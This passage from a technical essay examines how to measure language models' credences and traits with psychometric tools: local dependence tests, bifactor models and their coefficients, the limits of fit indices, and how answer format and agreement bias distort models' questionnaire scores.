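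Published checks on language models mostly use the between-model layout. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) computed Q3 for item pairs in several benchmarks and found an average close to zero. Only about 1% of pairs exceeded the adjusted threshold of 0.20 in ARC and in HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and 0.2% did in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper attributes the dependent pairs to shared templates or overlapping topics and concludes that local independence holds reasonably well.

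Many items can be dependent even when only a small share of pairs is. If a benchmark had 1,000 items in 100 clusters of ten near-copies, every item would belong to a cluster, yet fewer than 1% of the pairs would lie within one. The figure of 1% could therefore come from a few isolated duplicates or from clusters throughout the benchmark. Counting the items that have at least one dependent partner would show which is the case.

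Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for patterns among the dependent items. They analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Their method gives each model an overall ability and each item a difficulty, then places both on a map so that a model does better than expected on nearby items. If one dimension were enough, the map would have no structure.

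On one task about following directions, the 250 items split by correct answer into a group of 145 "No" items and a group of 105 "Yes" items. Items with the same correct answer were often neighbours elsewhere in the benchmark too. A model that tends to answer "No" has an advantage on all the "No" items, which makes them locally dependent even if their content is unrelated. However, "Yes" and "No" items could also differ in what they require of a model, so the grouping alone doesn't prove a response bias.

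A second experiment supports the bias explanation. Luo and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models on 2,399 items and found that the grouping by correct answer was stronger when they compared the probabilities of option labels than when they compared the texts of the options. The questions were the same, so differences in their content can't account for the change. The biases can also affect rankings. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers across BIG-Bench Hard, but removing the estimated effect of answer categories moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions.

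*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of whether similar wording produces dependence in a language model's own answers. A judge model, GPT-5.5, graded written responses using rubrics, which are lists of criteria, and decided separately whether each response met each criterion. For each rubric, the researchers fitted a one-factor model to the verdicts on 48 responses to one prompt, with response quality as the latent variable. The units are therefore responses, not propositions, but one model gives all the verdicts.

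Their version of Q3 avoids part of the circularity described above. To test a pair of criteria, they estimate each response's quality from all the other criteria, then correlate what the estimate leaves unexplained in the pair's verdicts. They set the threshold by simulation, as Christensen and colleagues advise, using artificial verdicts that satisfy local independence exactly. About 5% of pairs should exceed it by chance, in either direction.

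| Data set | Pairs flagged as positive | Pairs flagged as negative | Positive flags, least similar wording | Positive flags, most similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 6.0% | 6.0% | 3.9% (4.2%) | 23.5% (11.6%) |
| Science | 6.8% | 7.7% | 4.2% (3.6%) | 20.2% (12.2%) |
| RaR Science | 5.6% | 11.2% | 3.1% (2.7%) | 13.7% (10.3%) |
| RubricBench | 5.1% | 7.5% | 3.4% (4.1%) | 16.4% (10.7%) |
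| Average | 5.9% | 8.1% | 3.7% (3.7%) | 18.5% (11.2%) |

The figures in brackets are the rates expected by chance for pairs with that degree of similarity. The test flagged pairs of criteria with little shared vocabulary about as often as chance predicts, but it flagged the most similarly worded pairs well above the chance rate in every data set. This is good evidence that similar text makes a model's verdicts dependent. With only 48 responses per rubric, the test has little power, so the true share of dependent pairs is probably higher.

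In total, 14% of pairs are flagged, against the expected 5%, and most of the flags are negative. A negative flag means that an answer that meets one criterion is less likely to meet the other than the fitted quality predicts. Yazdani and colleagues say little about these flags. Competing criteria, such as completeness and brevity, would produce them. So would a one-factor model that overestimates how much the criteria share, and the fitted model does imply higher correlations on average than the verdicts show (0.125 against 0.090).

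They also report that fitted quality explains 73% to 85% of the dependence between verdicts, and take this as support for the model. The first worked case shows why that inference is limited. All the verdicts come from one judge, which receives nearly the same instructions every time. If the judge is more lenient towards long responses, its leniency affects all the criteria and becomes part of the fitted quality, so Q3 would not detect it at any threshold.

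### Modelling, merging and sampling

One remedy is to keep all the templates and give each cluster its own factor, as in the testlet model. With six copies and two different templates, this recovers the correct general variance of 0.30. The estimate is the product of the copies' correlations with each of the two different templates, divided by the correlation between those two templates: 0.30 × 0.30 / 0.30. It is fragile because the divisor is only one of the 28 correlations, and nothing else in the data can replace it.

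With 500 propositions, chance alone could easily move the correlation between the two different templates to 0.22 or 0.38, which would change the estimated general variance of the copies to 0.41 or 0.24. If the two templates happened to share a feature, such as a request for a yes-or-no answer, the estimate would be wrong however many propositions the researcher used. With only one different template, the researcher could not estimate the general variance. Adding a third or fourth different template would improve the estimate far more than adding another hundred copies.

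Merging the copies is simpler. The researcher averages the six answers and uses the average as a single indicator beside the other two. The general factor's share of the total score rises from 48% to 58%, while alpha falls from 0.91 to 0.58. The lower alpha is a better estimate of the general factor's share, which it now equals. Before merging, it was almost twice as large as that share. Alpizar and French object that merging hides how the individual items behave, but this matters less for paraphrases that nobody intends to study separately.

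Deciding which templates are copies is hard. High correlations are a poor guide, because two very different templates would also correlate highly if both measured credence well. Similar wording is not much better. The measure that Yazdani and colleagues used ignores word order, so it would treat "A. True, B. False" and "A. False, B. True" as identical, even though a bias toward one position or label would favor opposite answers in the two templates. Researchers should decide which templates are copies from their formatting features, before looking at the answers.

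Neither remedy helps with the eight paraphrases, which form a single cluster. The only solution there is to write templates with different formats. The next table keeps the first case's variances and the total of eight templates, but divides the templates evenly among several formats whose pulls are unrelated.

| Number of formats | Alpha | Content's share of the total score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 55% |
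| 2 | 0.94 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 82% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 89% |

Alpha falls as the score improves. A researcher who chose templates to maximise alpha, as questionnaire designers often choose items, would therefore pick the first row, which has the worst score. Formats with opposite biases improve the score further because, as in the balanced set of the previous section, the biases cancel in the total instead of being diluted.

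A researcher who samples formats must still decide which features to vary. If all eight formats are in English and the researcher scores every answer by the probability of its first token, any effect of those two choices is counted as an effect of content.

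## How can one tell whether a general factor survives?

When a researcher varies the formats and fits a bifactor model, the general factor will nearly always keep some variance. Whether it has "survived" the method factors depends on which of three claims the researcher wants to make:

- Propositions differ on the general factor, so its variance is above zero.
- The general factor accounts for most of the variance in a single answer.
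- The general factor accounts for most of the variance in an average over templates.

Users usually ask a question once, so it matters to them whether the general factor dominates a single answer. A researcher estimating a credence can average over as many templates as the budget allows, and needs the general factor to dominate that average.

Even a very small general factor can pass a test for variance above zero. In the balanced set of eight templates, suppose the researcher takes one average over templates 1, 4, 6 and 7 and another over templates 2, 3, 5 and 8. The position, label and agreement pulls cancel within each half, so the two averages share only the general factor, and their covariance equals its variance (0.50 in the example). With 500 propositions, this method would usually detect a general variance of 0.005, or half a percent of the variance in a single answer.

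Such a small variance might not even come from content. If reversing the list only half reverses the position pull, giving a loading of −0.5 instead of −1, the remaining pull adds about 0.009 to the covariance. Reporting only that the general variance differs significantly from zero therefore shows very little.

### Hierarchical omega, explained common variance and determinacy

Three coefficients address the other two claims. Rodriguez, Reise and Haviland review them in *Evaluating bifactor models* (2016). In the formulas below, every factor has a variance of 1, λ_jg is the loading of template j on the general factor, and λ_jm is its loading on method factor m.

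Hierarchical omega is the share of variance in a total score that is due to the general factor:

ω_h = (Σ_j λ_jg)² / variance of the total

If the factors are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is (Σ_j λ_jg)² + Σ_m (Σ_j λ_jm)² plus the sum of the unique variances. An average has the same hierarchical omega as the total.

Explained common variance is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain:

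ECV = Σ_j λ_jg² / (Σ_j λ_jg² + Σ_m Σ_j λ_jm²)

Hierarchical omega sums the loadings before squaring, so loadings of +1 and −1 cancel, whereas explained common variance squares each loading first, so a bias counts in full regardless of its direction. Explained common variance also excludes unique variance.

Factor determinacy is the correlation between the general factor and the best estimate of it that anyone can compute from the answers:

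determinacy = √(λ_g′ C⁻¹ λ_g)

Here λ_g is the column of general loadings and C is the covariance matrix of the answers. The expression under the root is the share of the factor's variance that the best weighted sum of the answers predicts. The three coefficients are easy to work out for the balanced set:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| General factor's share of a single answer | 0.50 / 1 | 0.50 |
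| Explained common variance | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.15) | 0.56 |
| Hierarchical omega | 64 × 0.50 / (64 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.10) | 0.98 |
| Determinacy | √0.976 | 0.99 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 8/7 × (1 − 8/32.8) | 0.86 |

The general factor accounts for only half of the variance in any one answer, but nearly all of the variance in the average. This is because the biases, which account for 40% of the variance in each answer, cancel out when the answers are averaged.

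Alpha is lower for the balanced set than for the eight paraphrases in one format (0.99), although the balanced set gives a much purer score. Alpha depends on the average correlation between templates. For each formatting feature, a template has the same setting as three of the others and the opposite setting from four, so the biases lower the average correlation from 0.50 to 0.44. This reduces alpha as if there were more noise in the total, even though the biases cancel there.

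The gap between a single answer and an average can be much wider. In the next table, the general variance falls to 0.05, the position and agreement variances rise to 0.30 each, and the label variance rises to 0.25.

| Measure | Original example | Weak general factor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a single answer | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Explained common variance | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Hierarchical omega | 0.98 | 0.80 |
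| Determinacy | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.86 | −1.14 |

With the weak general factor, format almost entirely determines any single answer the model gives, yet the general factor still accounts for 80% of the average over the eight templates. Whether it survives in the third sense therefore depends partly on the researcher's design, and the 0.80 is not evidence that the model answers consistently.

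Published cut-offs can mislead in the other direction. Researchers often calculate explained common variance for each item and treat values above 0.80 as support for a single dimension. In the original example, the value is 0.56 for every template. The set correctly fails this test because the answers have several dimensions, but the average is still an excellent measure of one of them.

Determinacy equals the square root of hierarchical omega in these two cases because the plain average is already the best estimate. The two values differ for the six copies and two different templates. There, the plain average correlates at 0.69 with the true general factor, and weighting the two different templates more heavily raises the correlation to 0.77, which is the determinacy.

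All these coefficients depend on the fitted model being correct. If a researcher uses only templates 1, 2, 5 and 6, which all list the supporting option first, the general factor absorbs the position pull and hierarchical omega is 0.96, although the content's actual share of the average is 0.74. Liao (2018), in *Several Issues Concerning the Use of Bifactor Model in Understanding Dimensionality*, recommends reporting these coefficients but warns that they may be less accurate when the model is misspecified.

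### Why good fit is weak evidence

Bifactor models can fit well even when they are wrong, so a good fit does not prove that the model is right. They tend to fit well in general, and they did fit better than the competing models in all three of Liao's data sets, which covered physical self-perception, ability in mathematics and science, and preparedness for disasters.

In *On the complexity of item response theory models*, Bonifay and Cai (2017) fitted several models to 1,000 random data sets. The bifactor model tended strongly to fit any of them, as did an exploratory factor model, in which indicators can load on any factor. A one-dimensional model showed very little of this tendency, even though it had one more free parameter. Its structure ruled out more patterns of data, so a good fit would have been stronger evidence for it.

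Bader and Moshagen disputed this in 2022. They fitted common factor models to three million random covariance matrices and concluded that the number of free parameters explained the differences in flexibility. If so, fit indices that penalise extra parameters would allow a fair comparison. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues replied in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models* (2025) that the 2022 study had used only positive correlations and discarded about 1.7 million cases in which at least one model failed to converge. The 2022 study had also compared models with different numbers of parameters, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of structure.

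Bonifay and colleagues instead compared models with equal numbers of parameters on 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 indicators. Three of the models were bifactor models, each with 48 free parameters:

| Number of narrower factors | Pairs of indicators that share a narrower factor | Matrices that met the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 of 120 | 41.7% |
| 4 | 24 of 120 | 35.0% |
| 5 | 18 of 120 | 29.6% |

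A model with fewer, larger factors can fit more patterns because it lets more pairs of indicators share something extra. This convincingly shows that counting parameters is not enough to measure flexibility. But a bifactor model would not necessarily pass the usual tests on random data. The threshold in the table was arbitrary and lenient, and Bader and Moshagen found that random data almost never produced values that researchers would accept. The flexibility therefore gives more reason to doubt a comparison that favors a bifactor model over a rival than to doubt a nearly perfect fit.

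The balanced set limits this flexibility because the researcher fixes the signs and sizes of the loadings in advance. With uncorrelated factors, the model has 12 parameters for 36 variances and covariances, which leaves 24 degrees of freedom. The same four factors would leave only 2 if all the loadings were free, so a good fit is much less likely to occur by chance when the loadings are fixed.

### Choosing between models by their fit

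Other research uses simulated data, whose true structure is known. In 2013, Murray and Johnson simulated three data sets of 500 people from a higher-order model, in which a general factor affects the indicators only through narrower factors. In two of the data sets, they added small extra correlations and loadings that none of the fitted models included. The bifactor model fitted those two data sets better than the higher-order model did. In the third, which had no such additions, the two models had identical fit indices.

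Three data sets are too few to rule out chance. In *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models in Cognitive Ability Research?* (2015), Morgan, Hodge and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 samples for each condition and left out the extra complications. When the true model had several correlated factors and no general one, most indices favored it in at least 99% of samples of 800. The results were much less clear when the true model was higher-order. In one set of conditions, among samples of 200 with one clear winner, the comparative fit index favored the bifactor model 46% of the time and the higher-order model only 18% of the time.

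The second result is less damaging than it looks, because a higher-order model is a special case of a bifactor model. The bifactor model is therefore still correct there, only less economical. The first result is also reassuring, since the indices did not falsely indicate a general factor in clean data. But real data are rarely clean, and the indices did worse when the simulated data were not clean either. The 2019 paper *Are fit indices used to test psychopathology structure biased?* simulated psychiatric symptoms from correlated factors with small complications, and the indices failed to identify the true model more often than not.

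Bader and Moshagen answered that the indices had worked properly, because the bifactor model really was closer to the complicated data. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022), in *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality in Quantitative Psychopathology Research*, agree that the model reproduced the data more closely, but deny that it therefore recovered the true structure. Both points are sound, because an index can measure closeness correctly and a researcher can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

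The same thing could easily happen with prompts. Suppose a language model has separate but moderately correlated credences for each answer format, and a few pairs of templates share an odd phrase. A bifactor model with free loadings could fit part of this pattern with its general factor. Its better fit would then reflect the odd phrases as much as any single credence.

### When the propositions come in clusters

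Grouping among the propositions can also inflate the general factor's loadings if the model ignores it. In *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, Strauss and Preacher study this problem for people in groups, such as students in schools. They simulated 7,500 people in 250 groups, with one factor for differences between groups and four correlated factors for differences within them. When they fitted a bifactor model that ignored the groups, its general loadings exceeded the true group-level loadings of 0.8 by an average of 0.25 when the within-group factors correlated at 0.35, and by 0.58 when they correlated at 0.70.

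They found a similar pattern in the mathematics and science scores of 8,074 American students from 211 schools. Their preferred model has one factor for schools and two for students, mathematics and science. A bifactor model that ignored the schools still fitted almost perfectly, with a hierarchical omega of 0.93 and an explained common variance of 0.88. In their view, a researcher would wrongly interpret this general factor as a property of individual students.

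The example shows that one can't tell from these coefficients which level a factor belongs to, but it doesn't show that there is no general factor. Within schools, the mathematics and science factors still correlated at 0.81. If a general factor replaced that correlation, it would explain roughly 81% of the common variance among students in the same school, not far below the 88%.

For one language model's answers, the clusters would be topics. The model might give higher credences to a researcher's statements about chemistry than to those about sport, perhaps because more of the chemistry statements are true. Suppose the general variance is 0.50, of which 0.30 lies between topics, and all the other variance lies within them.

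| Measure | All propositions | Within topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a single answer | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Explained common variance | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Hierarchical omega | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Here the general factor still dominates an average within topics, but it is far weaker in a single answer. A researcher can check this by subtracting each topic's average from its answers before computing the covariances, or by fitting a model with separate factors for topics and for individual answers.

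### Using the model to divide variance

Reise and his co-authors make a different case for the bifactor model, one that depends less on fit. Rodriguez, Reise and Haviland complain that researchers typically report that a bifactor model fits better without calculating the coefficients that would make the model useful. Pretorius and Padmanabhanunni (2025) make a similar case in a tutorial on confirmatory factor analysis. Even if the model is not the true structure, it can divide the variance and show whether one score adequately summarizes answers known to have several causes.

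The defence is reasonable, since no factor model is exactly true. However, the division depends on the model. The three models of position bias compared earlier fitted equally well but gave different estimates of the general variance. A researcher who calls the model only a tool still has to explain why it gives the right division.

Researchers can estimate the general factor's share of the variance in averages over the balanced set without fitting a bifactor model. The two balanced halves described above correlate at 0.50/0.525, or 0.95. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test twice as long, gives 2 × 0.95/(1 + 0.95), or 0.98. This matches hierarchical omega and requires only that the biases cancel within each half and that the halves share nothing but the general factor. Researchers have no such shortcut for a single answer if they want to know how much each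 bias contributes.

### Predicting new formats

A more demanding test is whether the general factor can predict answers under a template not used to estimate it. The researcher estimates the model from the original templates, fixes its parameters, and calculates each proposition's score on the general factor. The researcher then estimates the new template's intercept and loading from its answers to a small sample of propositions, and uses them with the scores to predict its answers to the rest.

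If the new template shares only the general factor with the old ones, and that factor accounts for half the variance in its answers, even a perfect measure of the factor would correlate with those answers at only √0.50, or about 0.71.

| Correlation of the average with | Eight paraphrases in one format | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| The average after dropping one template | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A new template in a different format | 0.52 | 0.70 |

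The balanced set nearly reaches the ceiling, while the paraphrases fall well short of it. Testing on a ninth paraphrase would not reveal this difference, because the average of the first eight would predict its answers at 0.94. The new format must therefore differ from all the old ones in a feature they share, as a bet or a request for a number would.

A correlation near the ceiling means the factor captures something the formats share. A lower but clearly positive correlation means the factor mixes content with influences specific to the old formats. A correlation near zero would suggest the factor reflects only those formats, provided the new template elicits meaningful answers. Since nobody knows the ceiling in advance, the researcher should estimate it by including other templates similar to the new one.

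### Stable loadings

Greene and colleagues recommend fixing a model's parameters in one sample and testing them in another. A researcher studying prompts could estimate the loadings from half the propositions and apply them to the other half. If the halves are random, the test mainly detects overfitting. Splitting by topic is more informative, because the answers a template produces may depend strongly on the language model's credences about history and hardly at all on its credences about medicine.

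They also describe a study in which Watts and colleagues dropped one of 15 psychiatric indicators at a time from a bifactor model. A general factor should hardly change when one indicator is removed, but correlations between the resulting factors ranged from about −0.9 to 0.9, so it was premature to call the factor "general".

If the loadings were unstable, the factor's meaning would change with the propositions or templates, and scores from different sets wouldn't be comparable. Stable loadings are necessary, but they don't show that the factor is free of bias. For example, the eight paraphrases in the first row of the table above pass the dropping test more easily than the balanced set does.

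### A rival without a general factor

The researcher should also compare the bifactor model with one that has only method factors, because the two predict very different correlations in the balanced set. If the method factors are uncorrelated and their loadings have the signs given earlier, the method-only model implies a negative correlation between templates 1 and 8, which differ in all three features. With the example's method variances, that correlation would be −0.40, compared with 0.10 under the bifactor model. The average correlation between all the templates would be −0.06 instead of 0.44.

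If the model without a general factor predicted new answers equally well, there would be no reason to keep the general factor. If it predicted them less well, the templates would have to share something besides those three pulls. What they share could still be a common style, so this comparison can't replace the test with new formats.

The comparison is also much weaker when the rival model allows its method factors to correlate, as the earlier example of two position factors showed. If the two models tied, the data would support a shared component but couldn't establish that a single underlying credence produces it.

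### Simulating known structures

Finally, the researcher can check whether the whole procedure would find a general factor where none exists. The researcher generates artificial answers from several known structures, such as one credence with method factors, method factors alone, and a separate credence for each format. The artificial data should have the same number of propositions and templates as the real study. The researcher then runs the same analysis on each data set, including any decisions to drop templates or add factors, and counts how often a general factor appears to survive.

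Finding a general factor in a real language model's answers is weak evidence that one exists if the analysis often reports one in data that has none. It is good evidence if the analysis rarely makes that mistake and usually detects a general factor when there is one. If the analysis misses most real general factors, a negative result is uninformative. Greene and colleagues also suggest fitting the factor model to random data, which shows how well it can fit because of its structure alone.

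It helps to write down the predictions before looking at the results. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* does this for intelligence tests. If the bifactor model is true, it should fit almost perfectly, and better than both a higher-order model and a network model, in which abilities influence one another without a general factor. When a language model gets each prompt in a fresh context, one answer can't directly influence another, so correlated credences are a more plausible rival than a network of answers.

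The artificial data shouldn't be too tidy. Greene and colleagues concede that many simulations, including their own, assume an unrealistically simple pattern of loadings. When simulating answers to prompts, the researcher could have two templates share an unusual phrase, make some position effects reverse only partly, and let the unique variance grow as credences approach certainty. A procedure that works only without such irregularities would be unreliable on a real model's answers.

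## How much of the variation in questionnaire answers comes from format?

Two studies from 2026 measure response biases in real models' answers to psychological questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with one another, while Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared thousands of versions of each question within each of 13 models. Both conclude that the way a question is asked often affects the answers more than the trait the questionnaire is supposed to measure does. Their percentages aren't comparable because the first study breaks down the variation between models and the second breaks down the variation within a single model's answers.

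### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items

Meyer and colleagues' equation, given earlier, combines a model's trait θ with its bias b towards one end of an answer scale whose midpoint is m. The trait raises agreement with forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things", and lowers agreement with reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool". With enough items for the noise to average out, a model's mean answers are

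forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5 a model has a trait of 3.5 and a bias of 0.8. It averages 4.3 on the forward items and 3.3 on the reverse items. Half the difference between these means is 0.5, which puts the trait half a point above the midpoint of 3. The average of the two means is 3.8, which is above the midpoint by 0.8, the bias.

Across many models, a difference in the trait moves the two means in opposite directions, and a difference in bias moves them in the same direction. Their covariance is therefore

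Cov(forward, reverse) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias and σ_θ² the variance of the trait. If the two are independent, each mean has a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b². Dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of variance due to bias:

σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means the respondents differ only in the trait, +1 means they differ only in bias, and 0 means the trait and bias contribute equally to their differences.

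Meyer and colleagues applied this test to a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). The test gives one correlation per trait.

| Respondents | Correlation of forward and reverse means | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81–90% |
| 20,993 people | −0.69 to −0.82 | 9–16% |

People who agreed more strongly that they worry tended to disagree that they keep their cool, but models that agreed more strongly with the first statement also tended to agree more strongly with the second. Noise pulls both correlations towards zero, so the true gap between models and people is, if anything, slightly wider.

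### Reverse keying and apparent consistency

Before psychologists calculate how consistent a questionnaire is, they recode the reverse-keyed items so that a high number always means more of the trait. The trait then affects all scores in the same direction, but the bias shifts scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions. The bias therefore raises the correlation between items with the same keying and lowers it between items with opposite keying.

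The next table calculates this for an invented ten-item questionnaire in which every item has a variance of 1. In the models, the trait contributes 0.08 of that variance and the bias 0.52. In people, the trait contributes 0.30 and the bias 0.05.

| Reversed items, out of 10 | Models: average correlation | Models: alpha | People: average correlation | People: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
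| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.81 |

When the questionnaire has no reversed items, the models' answers look more consistent than people's, although the models differ from each other much less in the trait than people do. Most of this consistency disappears when five items are reversed.

The real data follow this pattern closely. Meyer and colleagues used 29 instruments, made up of the five personality scales and 24 measures of willingness to take risks. Across these, the proportion of reversed items had a correlation of −0.95 with the average correlation between items. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was negative, as low as −0.52 on one task. (Ten items with five reversed form 25 pairs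 with opposite keying and only 20 with the same keying, so a large enough bias makes the average correlation negative.)

The 29 instruments also differ in subject, which could explain part of the trend. But when people answered the same instruments, the correlation was only −0.41. The equation predicts the −0.95 correlation once bias outweighs the trait, so that correlation isn't independent evidence.

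Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions. They varied whether the model could see the preceding items, whether they took its answer from its written text or from token probabilities, and whether the answer scale was reversed. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed it by at most 0.09. Mishandled negation isn't the cause either, since keeping only the reversed personality items without a negation changed the correlations between forward and reverse means by between −0.03 and +0.08.

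The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased than the open-weight ones, averaging 0.23 on the paper's measure compared with 0.48. Across all the models, bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. Even the leading models appeared to have noticeably different personalities depending on whether Meyer and colleagues scored the forward or the reversed items. Ten proprietary models are too few for a formal test, and they answered only under the standard condition.

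The paper gives a figure of 0.09 for people, but comparing the models' figures with it is unfair to the models. The human figure describes an average respondent, so the biases of people who lean towards the top of the scale and people who lean towards the bottom offset each other, whereas each model's own bias is counted. The bias shares in the first table don't have this problem.

### A bias in both directions

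Some models lean towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. If they had inherited people's agreement bias, which is usually a lean towards "yes", or acquired it from training to please users, most of them should lean the same way. Social desirability, the wish to make a good impression, doesn't explain the bias either, because it pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions. A model answering so as to appear calm agrees that it keeps its cool and denies that it worries, and the equation counts this as trait.

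A bias that all 56 models shared equally would not add to the bias share, because a constant does not change the covariance. The 81–90% therefore measures how much the models differ in their bias, not how biased they are.

Each model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire, but less stable between questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between gambles. Braun's counts suggest that the direction of the bias can change too. Mistral Small leaned towards "yes" on his English legal questions. On the German ones, its acceptance rate was 15 points higher when accepting a statement required a "no", which indicates a lean towards "no". The German questions also concerned a different task, so language may not be the reason for the change.

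The equation doesn't identify the source of the bias. When every item has the same answer scale, "strongly agree" always has the same position in the list and the same number. A preference for agreeing, for the last position or for the numeral 5 would therefore produce the same b. Reversing the scale for every item doesn't separate these preferences from the trait, because all the items still share one bias. Meyer and colleagues propose reversing it for only half of the items, which nobody has tried yet. This would cancel a preference for a position or a number, but not one for the word "agree".

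### What the bias share depends on

A bias share can be high because the bias is large or because the trait varies little. If people had a trait variance of 0.42 and a bias variance of 0.06, their bias share would be 13%. Models with the same bias variance but a trait variance of 0.01 would have a share of 86%. Assistants could plausibly have such low trait variance because developers have trained them towards similar manners. The large biases of individual models suggest that low trait variance isn't the whole explanation, but the share alone can't rule that out.

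Models do differ in the content of their answers when researchers ask them about something other than themselves. After Kriegmair and Wulff removed each model's constant bias from its word ratings, a model's departures from the consensus on particular words accounted for 4.8% of the variance on the pleasantness scale and 34.0% on the gender association scale. These departures also carried over between scales, since a model's departures on the other 13 scales predicted its departures on a held-out scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' departures did. Because each scale had only one prompt, some of these differences could still be formatting effects that vary from word to word.

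The forward–reverse test also assumes that both kinds of item measure the trait equally well. Suppose the trait variance is 0.10 and the bias variance is 0.05, so the true bias share is 33%. If the reversed items respond to the trait only a fifth as strongly as the forward items, the covariance is 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the correlation becomes +0.33 instead of −0.33. The formula then gives a share of 67%, twice the true figure.

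In the extreme case where the reversed items didn't measure the trait at all, the correlation would equal the square root of the true bias share in the forward items. The observed correlations of 0.61 to 0.81 would then imply bias shares of 37% to 66%, so bias would still be a major part of the differences between models, though not always the larger part.

Researchers disagree about whether the items measure any trait in models. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* found early on that models' answers deviate systematically from typical human answers. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares such testing to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may give a reading even though the arm has no pulse. In this view, low trait variance shows only that the questionnaire suits people and not models.

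In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the scores. Three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis, rated what 289 of the items were about. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable items negatively. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that models differ partly in how readily they claim to have experiences.

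A model that denies having feelings may reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". The equation would count these answers in the bias share, as a bias towards the bottom of the scale, even though the model responded to the content of both items.

The evidence for this reading is moderate. The rated properties explained 22.1% of the variation in the items' correlations with the component. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models fell by about 61%, which is what we would expect if the models no longer had to decide whether to claim feelings of their own. But the instruction also gave all the models the same person to imitate, which would reduce any differences between them.

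Ordinary agreement bias could also explain part of the component. The ten items with the strongest positive correlations range from feeling overwhelmed when upset to regarding colleagues as friends. Seven of the ten with the strongest negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, whose published version runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If Plisiecki and colleagues kept that order, a high number meant disagreement, so the negative correlations for those seven items would also point to a general readiness to agree.

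Some evidence suggests that questionnaires work better than this. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, by Jung, Lutz and colleagues, found moderate reliability across variations of items and prompts in 17 models, on tests of sexism, racism and morality. This conflicts less with Meyer and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because a stable bias also makes answers repeatable.

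### Five personas and 3,125 prompts per question

Schwager and colleagues studied how one model's answers to one question change with the prompt. They told each model to answer as one of five personas, such as a 28-year-old who enjoys photography, yoga and do-it-yourself projects. The persona is the only part of the prompt that is supposed to change the answer. They then wrote or collected five equivalent versions of each of four other parts:

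- the description of the persona
- the task instruction
- the questionnaire item ("Is talkative", "Has a lot to say" and so on)
- the option symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5)

Each of the five parts has five versions, so combining them gives 3,125 prompts per question. Schwager and colleagues tested 13 open-weight Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 14 billion parameters. They turned off step-by-step reasoning and gave the models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

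For each prompt, they recorded the probability the model gave to each of the five answers. They compared these distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. Suppose one prompt puts half the probability on "neutral" and half on "agree". If another prompt moves the "agree" half to "strongly agree", the distance is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it moves that half to "strongly disagree", the distance is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would treat the two changes as equal.

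The next table shows the average distance between the model's answer distributions for two prompts with the same persona and question. The last column shows the probability the model gave to anything other than a permitted answer, which Schwager and colleagues removed before comparing the distributions.

| Model | Distance, Big Five | Distance, Dark Triad | Probability outside the options, Big Five |
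|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 13% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 18% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.59 | 0.74 | 31% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.05 | 1.06 | 10% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.58 | 0.73 | 2% |
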